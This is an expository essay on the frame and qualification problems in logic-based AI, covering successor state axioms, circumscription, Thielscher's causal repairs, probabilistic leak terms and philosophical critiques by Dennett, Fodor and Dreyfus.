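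The reasoning uses only classical logic, so there are no rival histories to choose between. In the Yale example, only loading affects whether the gun is loaded, so the axiom is loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s). The gun is therefore still loaded after the wait, and the shot kills Fred. The same approach gives the right answer in the murder mystery. If the only way to die is to be shot with a loaded gun, and Fred was alive at the start, his death implies that the gun was loaded. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert, 1994) applied explanation closure, together with a companion assumption about which actions take place, to about a dozen test problems, including a version of the Yale example.

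### Counting again

For 50 actions and 200 fluents, the designer writes 200 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and 50 precondition axioms, which state when each action is possible. These 250 sentences replace up to 10,000 frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque would put the number of frame axioms nearer 20,000, because they count axioms stating that a fluent stays true separately from those stating that it stays false. The designer also needs sentences that distinguish the two actions in each of 1,225 pairs, but these all follow one pattern and a program can generate them.

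The saving depends on the new axioms being short, and they usually are. The length of each is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, which is usually small. If each of the 50 actions changes three fluents, the 200 axioms contain 150 effects in total, an average of less than one each.

### What "only if" assumes

The derivation depends on the completeness assumption. Without it, the designer has only the "if" half of the axiom, that painting a block blue makes it blue. The program needs the "only if" half, that the block cannot become blue in any other way, to conclude that moving the block does not change its colour.

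A designer who leaves a cause off the list can't fix the omission just by adding a sentence. Suppose the designer has finished the colour axiom and then remembers that moving an object into a pot of blue paint turns it blue. Adding this as a new sentence produces a contradiction when someone moves a red block into the pot. The new sentence implies that the block is blue afterwards, while the old axiom implies that it is not, because nobody has painted it. The designer has to add the pot to the list of effects and generate the axiom again. A program can regenerate the axiom, so the designer has little extra work, but someone still has to notice that the pot is missing from the list.

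In the telephone example, the program can now prove that q is still at home after the caller has looked up the number, and McCarthy and Hayes no longer need their "ad hoc" additions. The proof depends on the assumption that q goes out only if one of the listed actions makes q do so. Brachman and Levesque say that one limit of their version of the situation calculus is that it doesn't allow for hidden actions by others or unnamed events. A program can run into this trouble without a designer's involvement. If a robot leaves a red block on a table and later finds it blue, its observation contradicts its axioms.

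An open world therefore causes the same difficulty here as it did for preconditions. The designer no longer has to list what each action leaves alone, but does have to list everything that could change each fluent. This list is much shorter, and in a closed setting the designer may well be able to finish it. The precondition axioms are also "if and only if" sentences, so they too are correct only if the designer has thought of everything an action needs.

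### Indirect effects

Even a designer who knows all the causes may find them difficult to write down, because many changes follow from an action only indirectly. *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem* (Lifschitz, 2012) gives the example of Bob, who walks into a room holding his phone. The phone is then in the room too, because of a general law that if Bob is in the room and is holding the phone, the phone is in the room.

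The simplest explanation closure axiom for this example is that something comes to be in the room only if it enters. The phone did not perform the action of entering, so the axiom contradicts the general law. To avoid this, the designer must work out the law's consequences in advance and add "or someone holding it enters" to the axiom. Similarly, the position axiom for the spoon in the cup must allow for someone moving the cup and, if the cup is in a box, for someone moving the box. Researchers have written procedures that compile general laws into successor state axioms, but the procedures work only for some kinds of laws.

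Minimising change does not give the right answer either. When Bob enters the room, either the phone comes in with him or he stops holding it. Each of these histories has one change that the other lacks, so minimising change does not favour the first, just as it did not favour the history in which the gun stays loaded.

Lifschitz argues that the "frame default" Reiter proposed in 1980 works better. It is a rule for concluding that a fluent will hold after an action if it holds now and it is consistent to assume that it still will. After the Yale example, most researchers doubted that such defaults could solve the frame problem. But Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested Reiter's default. They tested one that minimised abnormality.

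Reiter's default would not have solved the problem by itself. If the law about shooting is an ordinary implication, the program can also use it backwards, assuming that the person survives and concluding that the gun was not loaded. The default then cannot keep the gun loaded, and the unexpected history returns. Writing each effect as a one-way rule prevents this, because the program can then derive the death but not the unloading. The gun therefore stays loaded by default, and the person dies. One-way rules also solve the problem of Bob's phone. From "Bob is in the room holding the phone", the program derives that the phone is in the room, and it has no rule for deriving that he let go of it.

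Such rules became practical after 1987, when researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already worked in a similar way. Prolog treats "not p" as established when it tries and fails to prove p. Later programs, called answer set solvers, could compute all the sets of conclusions that a set of such rules supports. A designer who remembers the pot of paint can add a rule that overrides the default without causing a contradiction, but the program will still predict the wrong colour if nobody mentions the pot.

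Lifschitz's main evidence that the method works outside toy examples is the RCS Advisor, a program for the Space Shuttle. The Reaction Control System (RCS) manoeuvred the shuttle in space, and the program checked whether it could still do so when several of its parts had failed. Flipping a switch directly changed only the state of the switch, and all the other effects followed from rules that described the device. Lifschitz says this is why the programmers used the frame default instead of explanation closure.

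### Simultaneous actions, chance and computing time

The basic successor state axiom describes one action at a time. If two people lift opposite ends of a table together, the glasses on it stay upright, although lifting either end alone would tip them over. A designer can let the result function take a set of actions and assume by default that the set has all the effects of its members, but exceptions like the table require additional laws about combinations of actions.

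Uncertain outcomes also cause problems because Reiter's solution, as Brachman and Levesque note, depends on every action having a definite effect. No condition on the situation before a coin toss determines whether the coin will land heads, so there is nothing to write for P. One way round this is to treat the toss as a choice by nature between two actions, "land heads" and "land tails", each with a definite effect. Gradual changes, such as an object moving as someone pushes it across a room, require a richer representation of time than a series of separate situations.

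Short axioms can also require long computations. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, argues that successor state axioms solve the representational frame problem but not the inferential one. To describe the world fully after ten actions, a program with 200 fluents may have to apply a successor state axiom 2,000 times, mostly to establish that nothing has changed. STRIPS avoided this work by leaving unaffected facts in place. Thielscher's fluent calculus works similarly within classical logic, with axioms that update a whole state at once.

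### How far the problem is solved

Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the frame problem, holds that a full solution must handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects. He concludes that "the dust has settled" and that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved", so that even researchers who work strictly within logic no longer regard it as a serious obstacle. Lifschitz considers the frame default in particular to have been "fully exonerated" by 2001, the year the paper on the RCS Advisor came out.

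These verdicts seem right for McCarthy and Hayes's problem, since a designer who can list the effects of actions now has several ways to avoid writing out the non-effects. They also depend on the assumption that the fluents are sensibly chosen, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor disputed. But the successes come from settings where people could list all the effects. Engineers had designed the switches and wires that the RCS Advisor reasoned about, and could describe how each part worked and how it might fail. Nobody has such a description of a kitchen or a street, where the same axioms will sometimes give a valid proof that something has stayed the same when it has changed.

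## The logicians' answer to the qualification problem

Reiter's axioms removed most of the sentences about what an action leaves unchanged, but they still need a complete list of the conditions each action requires. Logicians tried to do without that list by assuming by default that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply otherwise.

### Three operators from 1969

McCarthy and Hayes sketched the first version of this idea with three operators. For any sentence F, normally(F) means that F is usually true, and consistent(F) means that F does not contradict the sentences the program already has. A program that has both may add probably(F), which means that F is likely but not proven.

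For the telephone call, the designer weakens the dialling law: if q is at home when p dials q's number, then normally p is in conversation with q afterwards. The program can then conclude that the call will probably succeed without proving that the telephone system is working, unless it has sentences that rule this conclusion out, such as one stating that the system is out of order and another stating that no call gets through when it is.

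Under another rule, a sentence counts as probable if it follows from several others that are each probable. This is too permissive for long proofs. If a plan depends on 100 independent premises that are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%.

Consistency was a worse difficulty, because no procedure can decide in every case whether a sentence is consistent with a set of others. McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged this and suggested settling for whatever a particular proof procedure could show. Their rules also added sentences without removing any. If a program derived that the call would probably succeed, and was then told that the telephone system was out of order, it would end up with both "probably" and "probably not". McCarthy and Hayes meant such a clash to start a search for the contradiction, but did not describe the search.

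### The inventive dunce

In 1980 McCarthy returned to the problem with an imaginary conversation about the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. A man whom McCarthy calls "an inventive dunce" hears the puzzle and proposes crossing by a bridge half a mile upstream. When the questioner objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the man replies that it doesn't rule one out. The questioner excludes bridges, and the man suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. The questioner gives up and tells him the solution. The man then objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and later that a sea monster might swallow it.

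The dunce's suggestions are all consistent with the wording of the puzzle, so translating it into logic would not refute them. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add that there is no other way to cross and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people understand the puzzle without being told this. He wanted a general rule that would lead a program to the ordinary reading.

If the program assumed that nothing exists except what the puzzle mentions, it would conclude that there are no oars and that nobody can row. McCarthy avoided this by putting an "unless" in the common-sense law about boats: a boat can be used to cross unless something prevents it. The program then has to assume only that nothing prevents the crossing, which rules out missing oars.

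The theory must then treat "things that may prevent the use of the boat" as objects, alongside boats and people. McCarthy expected some philosophers to dislike such objects, and he challenged them to express the sentence "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without them.

### Circumscription

McCarthy used circumscription to rule out obstacles that the facts do not require. Let P(x) mean that x prevents the crossing, and let A be a sentence that combines all the facts about what might do so. To circumscribe P in A is to adopt every sentence of this form:

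A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

Here Φ stands for any property the program tries in place of P. A(Φ) means that the facts would still be true if Φ replaced P throughout. The next part means that everything with property Φ also has property P. If both hold, the program may conclude that everything with property P also has property Φ, so the two properties cover the same things. This makes P as narrow as the facts allow.

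Suppose the program has two facts about obstacles:

leaks(boat) → P(leak)

missing(oars) → P(lack-of-oars)

The program first tries a Φ that applies to nothing. The facts fit this Φ only if the boat doesn't leak and the oars aren't missing, since a leak or missing oars would be an obstacle. The second part of the formula is trivially true. So if the boat doesn't leak and the oars aren't missing, nothing prevents the crossing.

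This conclusion still has conditions, as does the one in McCarthy's own example of a program that has to move a block. His program must find the conditions among its facts or conjecture them by circumscribing again. For the boat, the program can circumscribe "leaks" and "missing" together with P. No fact implies that anything leaks or is missing, so it concludes that the boat is sound, the oars are there and nothing prevents the crossing. The law about boats then implies that people can cross.

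If we add the fact that the boat leaks, a Φ that applies to nothing no longer fits, because the facts now imply that the leak is an obstacle. The narrowest property that fits is being the leak. The program therefore concludes that the leak is the only obstacle and can no longer derive that people can cross. It still concludes that the oars are there. Nobody has to delete a sentence, because the new fact changes A and the formula then gives a different result.

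McCarthy insisted that circumscription leaves ordinary logic unchanged. The program adds conjectures to its facts and then reasons from both in the usual way. How far to trust a conjecture depends on the setting. By convention, a puzzle has no relevant objects beyond those that its text and common sense supply. But if six people on a real river bank posed the same problem to someone, the absence of a bridge would be only a hypothesis.

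The facts can also leave a choice open. If the program knows only that the boat leaks or the oars are missing, it concludes that exactly one of these is true but can't determine which. Such choices become a serious problem when one action can create an obstacle to another.

### The potato in the tail pipe

*Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) shows this with two actions, putting a potato in a car's tail pipe and starting the engine. Each succeeds unless something abnormal prevents it. For example, the potato may be too heavy, or the pipe may be blocked. Suppose someone tries to put a potato in the pipe and then start the engine. Nothing suggests any trouble with the first action, so the potato should go in and the engine should fail to start.

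A program that only minimises disqualifiers cannot reach this conclusion. In the expected history, the potato goes in and the engine doesn't start. In another, the potato is too heavy, the pipe stays clear and the engine starts. Each history has a failure that the other lacks, so both are minimal, and the program can conclude only that one of the two actions will fail. The Yale shooting problem has the same structure. In its unwanted history, a gun becomes unloaded for no reason. These unwanted histories are called anomalous models, and Thielscher credits Lifschitz with finding them in 1987.

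Assuming as few obstacles as possible can leave a robot unable to act, even if it has no plan to create an obstacle. In a later example by Thielscher, a robot can move a block or glue it to the table. The axioms cover every sequence of actions open to the robot, including gluing the block and then trying to move it. One minimal model avoids the failure at the end of that sequence by making the block immovable from the start. The robot therefore cannot conclude that it can move the block now, even if it never intends to use the glue. Each action is impossible in at least one minimal model, which, as Thielscher puts it, leaves the robot "paralyzed".

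The two histories of the potato differ in that the potato causes the engine to fail, whereas nothing causes the potato to be too heavy. Thielscher repairs the problem by treating "this action has a disqualifier" as a fluent. The program assumes that this fluent is false at the start unless the facts imply otherwise. After that, by the law of inertia, it keeps its value until an action changes it, like any other fluent.

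In the example, the direct effect of putting the potato in the pipe is that the potato is there. One causal rule adds that the pipe is blocked, and another adds that starting the engine now has a disqualifier. The program compares histories only by the abnormalities in their initial situations, so this disqualifier does not count against the expected history, which begins with no abnormalities. The rival history begins with two, a potato that is too heavy and a disqualifier for putting it in the pipe, so the program rejects it.

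Shoham's preference for later changes also gives the right answer here, because causes usually come before their effects. To show where it fails, Thielscher imagines a driver who parks in a neighbourhood with a "tail pipe marauder". After a while there may or may not be a potato in the pipe. A program that assumes every disqualifier it cannot prove is absent will predict that the engine starts. Thielscher's theory makes no prediction, which is more sensible.

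The repair also helps a program explain failures. Suppose the listed causes of a failed start are a blocked pipe, an empty tank, a low battery and an engine fault. If the car doesn't start, and the driver knows that the pipe is clear and the tank has petrol, the program concludes that the battery is low or the engine is faulty. But the car might fail to start, then start after the driver waits without fixing anything. None of the four causes can explain this, because each would have lasted through the wait. Thielscher lets the program classify such a failure as "miraculous", but only when no listed cause can explain it.

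The later theory also allows for accidents, which don't normally recur. If a robot drops a block, it first assumes an accident and tries again. If it drops the block a second time, it concludes that it can't carry that block. Thielscher reports that a programming language using this approach has successfully controlled robots.

### Which problem the solutions address

Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, stayed closer to McCarthy's method by using nested abnormality theories, a form of circumscription in which a designer can minimise different things in separate blocks of axioms. This let Kartha combine a solution to the frame problem with one to the qualification problem.

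Other researchers worked on disqualifiers that follow from general constraints. Ginsberg and Smith began by showing that a list of obstacles grows quickly, because each new arrangement of blocks requires another exception. A block cannot move to a place that another block occupies, unless a rod joins the two, because the second block then moves out of the way. But if a third block stands behind the second, neither can move.

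Ginsberg and Smith's alternative is to have the program compute an action's result as if nothing could go wrong, then check whether the result violates a constraint, such as that two blocks cannot be in the same place. If it does, the action has a disqualifier. This check takes hardly longer than computing the result. But the designer must still specify which constraints can block which actions. An engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, but this alone does not determine whether a potato in the exhaust stops the engine or the engine blows the potato out, and Ginsberg and Smith point out that a potato in an exhaust nozzle would surely not keep the space shuttle on the ground.

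Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, object that no existing solution dealt with the problem McCarthy had raised. In their view, solving it requires a program that can tolerate its own mistaken conclusions and correct them when it learns more. They direct the objection at Lin and Reiter, who had derived hidden preconditions from constraints. It seems fair in that case, since no constraint known in advance would cover Vo and Foo's example of an alien interfering with a bullet. They do not direct it at Ginsberg and Smith, whom they credit with formalising the original problem, although Thielscher lists them among those who narrowed it.

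Vo and Foo found Patrick Doherty and Jonas Kvarnström's work closest in spirit to the original. In *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints* (2000), Kvarnström and Doherty describe the qualification problem as a class of related problems. One of their examples, which Vo and Foo repeat, shows how disqualifiers can interact with indirect effects. A passenger who is at the gate with a ticket can normally board the plane. But if he put a gun in his pocket at home, the gun has moved to the gate with him as an indirect effect of his own movements. The gun now prevents him from boarding, and trying to board also gets him arrested.

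Vo and Foo also object that this approach and Thielscher's cover only whether an agent can carry out an action, when they should cover whether each of its effects occurs. A shot at someone in a bullet-proof jacket may not kill them, but it still makes a noise and empties the cartridge. The objection is weaker against Thielscher. His 1996 paper proposed separate fluents for an action's failure to produce a particular effect, with the example of a shot that leaves its target alive, and his later paper covers a robot that picks up a block but drops it on the way. Vo and Foo also worry that his combination of circumscription and default rules may contain unnoticed anomalies. That worry is harder to dismiss, because researchers took several years to notice the anomalies in McCarthy's method.

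### The answer from probability

Some people suggested to McCarthy that the dunce's bridge could be ignored because it is improbable. McCarthy replied that nobody can give a probability to the whole situation in the puzzle, cannibals included, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. His more general objection was that people picture the normal river and boat before they have a sample space, which is the set of possible outcomes over which probability is distributed. Something other than probability must therefore produce the normal picture.

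In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes agreed that their formalism would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events. But they objected to attaching a number to every sentence, partly because the information needed to choose the numbers is usually unavailable.

One reply is that a sample space doesn't have to contain sea monsters by name. It can contain a single outcome that stands for "something else". The leaky noisy-OR, a standard formula for combining several possible causes of one event, works this way. Suppose a designer has listed some causes that can stop a car from starting. Let pᵢ be the probability that cause i, if present, is enough to stop it. Let λ be the probability that the car fails to start when none of the listed causes is present. This λ is the leak term, and it covers every cause that the designer left out. If the causes act independently, then:

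P(failure) = 1 − (1 − λ) × ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The product includes only the causes that are present. The car starts only if none of them stops it and nothing unlisted does either.

Suppose that λ is 0.01, that a weak battery stops the car with probability 0.4, and that a potato in the tail pipe does so with probability 0.9:

| Listed causes present | Calculation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.99 | 1% |
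| Weak battery | 1 − 0.99 × 0.6 | 40.6% |
| Potato | 1 − 0.99 × 0.1 | 90.1% |
| Both | 1 − 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 94.1% |

A driver who knows that none of the listed causes is present can expect the car to start. Learning that there is a potato in the tailpipe reverses that expectation, as learning of a leak does in the boat example.

The formula also helps with diagnosis. Suppose the battery is weak on 5% of mornings, and ignore potatoes. The chance of failure is 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.4), or about 3%. If the car doesn't start, the probability that an unlisted cause was at work is 0.01 divided by 0.0298, or about 34%. If a test shows the battery is sound, this rises to 100%. The program can then infer that something else is wrong, but not what. Its leak term is a placeholder for unnamed causes, like McCarthy's "something" that prevents the crossing and Thielscher's miracles.

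Unlike those two, the leak term has a size, which a program can estimate from experience. Tenenberg's *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem* proposes that an agent record how often its actions succeed when certain preconditions hold just beforehand. If a car has started on 990 of 1,000 mornings with a good battery and a clear tail pipe, a reasonable estimate of λ is 0.01, and nobody needs to know what went wrong on the other ten. This partly answers the complaint that the numbers are unavailable. It also lets a program take into account whether unlisted causes spoil one attempt in a hundred or one in a million, while a program that circumscribes reaches the same conclusion either way.

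The leak term therefore answers part of McCarthy's objection, because it allows for sea monsters without anyone having to think of them. But someone still has to decide that the problem involves a battery, a tail pipe and an engine before writing the formula, and McCarthy thought this normal picture had to come first. The estimate also holds only for conditions like those in which the agent collected its record. After 1,000 mild mornings, a λ of 0.01 may be far too low on the first morning of a hard frost, and nothing in the formula indicates the change.

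### Taking the facts into account

Logicians have a good answer to what a program should conclude when it knows of no disqualifier, but that answer does not help the program find one. According to McCarthy, the correctness of a circumscribed conclusion depends on whether the program has "taken into account" all the relevant facts, and circumscription does not supply those facts. In his blocks example, he noted that the result depended on how good the program was at finding all the relevant statements.

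A person who sees water in the bottom of the rowboat will suspect a leak. A program will infer one only if somebody has given it a sentence connecting water in a boat with leaks and it retrieves that sentence before it circumscribes. Otherwise it will apply the rule correctly and conclude that the boat is sound.

McCarthy was still working on the qualification problem 24 years after he named it. In a note on air travel, McCarthy (2001) describes a program that plans a journey from Glasgow to Moscow via London. The traveller needs a ticket, and the program concludes that he will arrive. If someone then adds that he loses his ticket in London, the program can no longer show that the plan works, but it can show that a plan with an extra step, buying another ticket, does. Nobody has to change an existing sentence, which is what McCarthy meant by elaboration tolerance. He called the note tentative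 because he had learnt of an error in his version of the formalism and had not yet fixed it.

The same note discusses conditions that no designer would want to state, such as that the traveller is wearing clothes, can walk and speaks English. McCarthy considered grouping them under a single abnormality and having the program assume that it was absent. He gave two reasons why this "doesn't work well enough". The designer still has to mention every condition to circumscribe it. And if one condition fails, such as when the traveller needs a wheelchair, the program can no longer assume the abnormality is absent, even though it still has to deal with the other conditions. He had ideas for solving both difficulties, but wrote that they "require details".

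Even if a designer could list every condition, computing time would still be a problem. Before a program can assume that an action has no disqualifier, it must check that the assumption is consistent with the rest of its information. Thielscher acknowledged that a standard reasoning system must do this by considering and excluding every disqualifier on the list, which is the work the assumption was supposed to save. A driver starts the car without thinking about potatoes. Thielscher suggested that a program might do the same on some parallel architecture, where the rule about potatoes would stay idle until a piece of information activated it. He left open how the program would determine which information should activate which rule.

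## The philosophers' view that relevance cannot be captured by rules

The logicians left open how a program finds the facts that matter before it starts to reason from them. Philosophers made this their main question and borrowed the name "frame problem" for a wider version of it, which is how any thinker, human or machine, picks out what is relevant and ignores the rest. Some philosophers concluded that no set of rules could do this. If they are right, adding more rules to a brittle program will never eliminate its brittleness.

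### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the wider problem with a story about three robots. R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 has in its memory the fact that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it does not work out that the bomb will come out with the battery.

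The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it starts on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. Their next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore.

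R1's mistake is a case of the ramification problem, since the bomb moves with the wagon. A causal rule of the kind logicians later wrote would prevent it, but would not help R1D1 or R2D1, which run out of time because they derive too much. Labeling implications as irrelevant saves R2D1 no work, because it has to derive each one first. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky making a similar point about logic. Every axiom permits new conclusions, so axioms about relevance would leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add more about their irrelevance. Dennett concluded that a system has to leave most of its knowledge unexamined.

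People seem to use what is relevant all the time without reviewing everything they know. Dennett's example is making a turkey sandwich at midnight. The plan depends on countless facts, including that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that the turkey will move with the plate. Nobody runs through these facts one by one. Yet someone making the sandwich would act differently on learning that the turkey was poisoned, and would be surprised to find the beer glass glued to the shelf. The background facts must therefore affect behaviour, and Dennett wanted to know how they could do so quickly enough for the person to act.

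He treated McCarthy's qualification problem as part of this question. That stretches McCarthy's term, which covers only the conditions an action needs, but disqualifiers such as the potato in the tail pipe are good examples of what a thinker has to ignore.

Some researchers tried to settle in advance what a program should ignore. Minsky's "frames" and Roger Schank's "scripts" were stored descriptions of typical situations, which let a program assume the normal details and check for certain departures from them. Dennett observed that these programs did well when events followed the stereotype or a variation the designer had anticipated, but usually could not recover otherwise. The wider frame problem explains this brittleness. The designer had decided what would be relevant, and the program could not revise that decision.

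### Hayes's complaint

Patrick Hayes, who with McCarthy had described the original problem, objected to the new use of the name. In a letter to Dennett he called the wider problem "the whole pudding". Gryz quotes him as saying that the philosopher Jerry Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas".

Hayes was right that the philosophers had changed the subject. A compact notation can solve the original problem, but no notation will pick out relevant facts by itself. Dennett admitted that he was appropriating the term, but argued that solutions to the original problem might only move a deeper difficulty elsewhere, and that this difficulty then deserved the name. The history of circumscription supports him, since circumscription gives sensible conclusions only after something else has found the relevant facts. McCarthy received Dennett's essay more warmly than Hayes might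 have. In his notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he welcomes a philosopher "in a helpful frame of mind" and agrees that understanding the mind requires thinking about actual mechanisms.

### Fodor's argument from holism

Dennett thought the wider problem was difficult for everyone who wanted to explain thinking. Fodor thought it might defeat one theory in particular, that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols.

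Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, calls a mental process "encapsulated" if it can use only some of what a person knows. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even if you are certain that the friend would never hurt you, because the blink reflex has no access to that belief. Perception has a similar limit. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after you learn that they are equal. Planning and deciding what to believe are unencapsulated, because they can draw on anything a person knows.

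Across several works, he built on this contrast an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Any belief may bear on any other, given suitable background beliefs. The price of copper has nothing to do with a telephone call, unless thieves have been stealing telephone cable for scrap.
2. Nobody can therefore draw a boundary in advance around the beliefs that a decision will require.
3. Classical computation needs such a boundary, because it works through symbols step by step and has limited time.
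4. People have no such boundary, yet they quickly find enough of the relevant beliefs to get by.
5. Classical computation therefore cannot explain how people think.

Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, defines "classical" computation as the manipulation of symbols by rules that apply to their form, as the rules of long division apply to written numerals. This creates a further difficulty for relevance, which depends on the surrounding beliefs. A sentence about the price of copper has the same form whether or not there are cable thieves about, so a system cannot tell from its form alone whether it matters to the telephone call.

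The third premise is tempting because checking combinations of beliefs takes far longer than checking beliefs one at a time. Suppose a program has a million beliefs, about as many as Cyc had axioms in 1995, and can check a million items per second, so that it can check every belief in one second. But the price of copper matters only in combination with other beliefs. Checking all of the roughly 500 billion pairs of beliefs would take nearly six days, and checking every set of three would take more than 5,000 years.

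However, a program can be free to use any of its beliefs without checking them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an internet search engine, which can search several billion pages in a fraction of a second and find every one that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". It does this with an index, which doesn't restrict which pages can turn up. The encyclopedia adds, in Fodor's defence, that a person has to type in the two words, while the puzzle was how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task.

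This defence preserves the puzzle but weakens the argument. The third premise is false if it means that only a bounded search can be fast. The remaining puzzle is that nobody had explained how the search terms are chosen, which does not prove that no explanation exists. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, sketched one possible explanation. Natural-language sentences would combine the results of several specialised mental modules, and a "supposer" would generate new sentences to consider. The mind would then choose between them using principles that people already need for judging testimony and interpreting conversation. Carruthers suggested that such a system could run in a reasonable time.

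### Sleeping dogs and good-enough reasoning

Drew McDermott, who had helped to devise the Yale shooting problem, pointed out that AI programs could already keep their beliefs up to date with little computation. When something changes, a program alters the data about that thing and leaves the rest alone. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, and STRIPS implements it with add and delete lists. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, and never examines its data about the teapot. The amount of computation depends on how much the robot changes, regardless of how much other data it has stored.

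Fodor replied that the robot still has to decide when it has updated enough. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot stopped too early. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

One response is that people also stop too early. McDermott noted that they often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as beginners do in chess. The economist Herbert Simon had already developed a theory of "bounded rationality", in which a thinker with limited time and memory settles for a good enough choice. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* similarly argues that Fodor relied on a standard of rationality that nobody could meet, and that we should adopt an achievable one.

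Fodor answered that human limits do not explain human success. The Stanford Encyclopedia agrees that a rule of thumb for limiting the search leaves open where the limit should fall, and it refers readers to the philosopher Sheldon Chow on this point. A program that considered only the first ten facts in its memory would be fast and fallible, but it would rarely succeed even at a simple task like making a sandwich.

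Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, turned this answer into a dilemma. If a program picks its shortcuts to suit the situation, it must already be able to tell what is relevant there. If it uses the same shortcuts everywhere, there is no reason to expect the facts it skips to be the irrelevant ones. The second half seems too strong, because a fixed shortcut can suit its surroundings well if evolution, training or a careful designer selected it for them. But that shortcut may fail in different surroundings, so escaping the dilemma this way can make a program brittle.

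Much of the disagreement comes from treating two problems as one. The encyclopedia distinguishes a computational problem, how to confine reasoning to what is relevant with a reasonable amount of computation, from an epistemological problem, how a set of sentences could capture relevance at all. The sleeping dog strategy addresses the amount of computation, while Fodor's objections mostly concern whether the program considers the right things. Samuels, who wrote in 2010 about the "many problems" of relevance, still regards relevance as a genuine concern for classical models. People cannot survey all their beliefs, so they must use some process that requires less computation, and many researchers doubt that anyone can specify that process in classical terms.

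### Fridgeons and grue

The sleeping dog strategy also assumes that most facts stay the same when something happens. Fodor challenged this assumption by inventing the property of being a "fridgeon". A particle is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, then switching the fridge on changes a fact about every particle in the universe, which is more changes than anyone could list.

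This is no obstacle to writing the facts down. One sentence is enough:

fridgeon(x, s) ↔ on(fridge, s)

A program can store whether the fridge is on and work out which particles are fridgeons when it needs to. But Fodor was asking what justifies the law of inertia. "Most things do not change" is true only relative to a choice of what to count, and he wanted to know what principle excludes fridgeons from the count.

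The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar difficulty about learning from experience. Suppose "grue" applies to green things before midnight tonight and to blue things afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first predicts green emeralds tomorrow and the second predicts blue ones. Goodman's example shows that generalising from past cases works only with suitable concepts, and Fodor's shows that the same is true of assuming that things stay as they are.

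Gryz replies that Fodor did not need to invent a property. The exact location of an elementary particle is a perfectly natural property, and it changes even more often than being a fridgeon does. People ignore it because it has no bearing on anything they do. On this view, choosing the right concepts is part of choosing what is relevant, so fridgeons raise Dennett's problem again. In a logical program, the designer solves that problem by deciding which fluents to include. The example does not show that such programs fail, but it does show that they rely on a person to make some of the judgments about relevance.

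The resemblance to Goodman's puzzle led the philosopher James Fetzer to argue that the frame problem is a case of the problem of induction, which is how to justify conclusions about the future. Hayes disputed this, and Dennett had already given a reason to reject it. Suppose R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect of its action. It assigns 0.7864 to the wheels making a noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. Even with perfect induction, R1D1 still has to pick out the one relevant probability before the bomb goes off.

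### The regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, argued that rules could not determine relevance because each context a program had to recognise would depend on a wider one. To recognise two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must first recognise that they are in a face. To recognise the face, it must first separate features such as hair from shadows and highlights. Those features matter only in some broader setting, such as a room where one would expect people. The program must also recognise this setting and treat it as a social scene, so that it attends to the people and not to the clouds. Dreyfus concluded that the AI researcher "is faced with a regress of contexts".

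Someone who believes in rules can reply that the regress stops at some very broad context that never changes. They can also point out that a program doesn't have to work in a fixed order. It can consider "these are eyes" and "this is a face" together, let each support the other, and accept both if they fit the picture better than the alternatives.

Wheeler restated the argument by supposing that every item a system stores is neutral about context, as a bare record of light and dark patches would be. The system then needs a rule to determine when an item matters. If that rule is also neutral about context, the system needs another rule to determine when to apply it, and so on. The regress continues only if the items at every level are neutral in this way.

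Wheeler's counterexample is a female cricket looking for a mate. Her eardrum vibrates more on the side nearer to a sound, and she turns towards that side. Two nerve cells connect her ears to her movements, and their timing matches the rhythm of the male's song, so a sound with any other rhythm does not make her turn. Barbara Webb built a robot that worked on this principle. Neither the cricket nor the robot has to classify a sound and then decide whether it is relevant, because an irrelevant sound has no effect.

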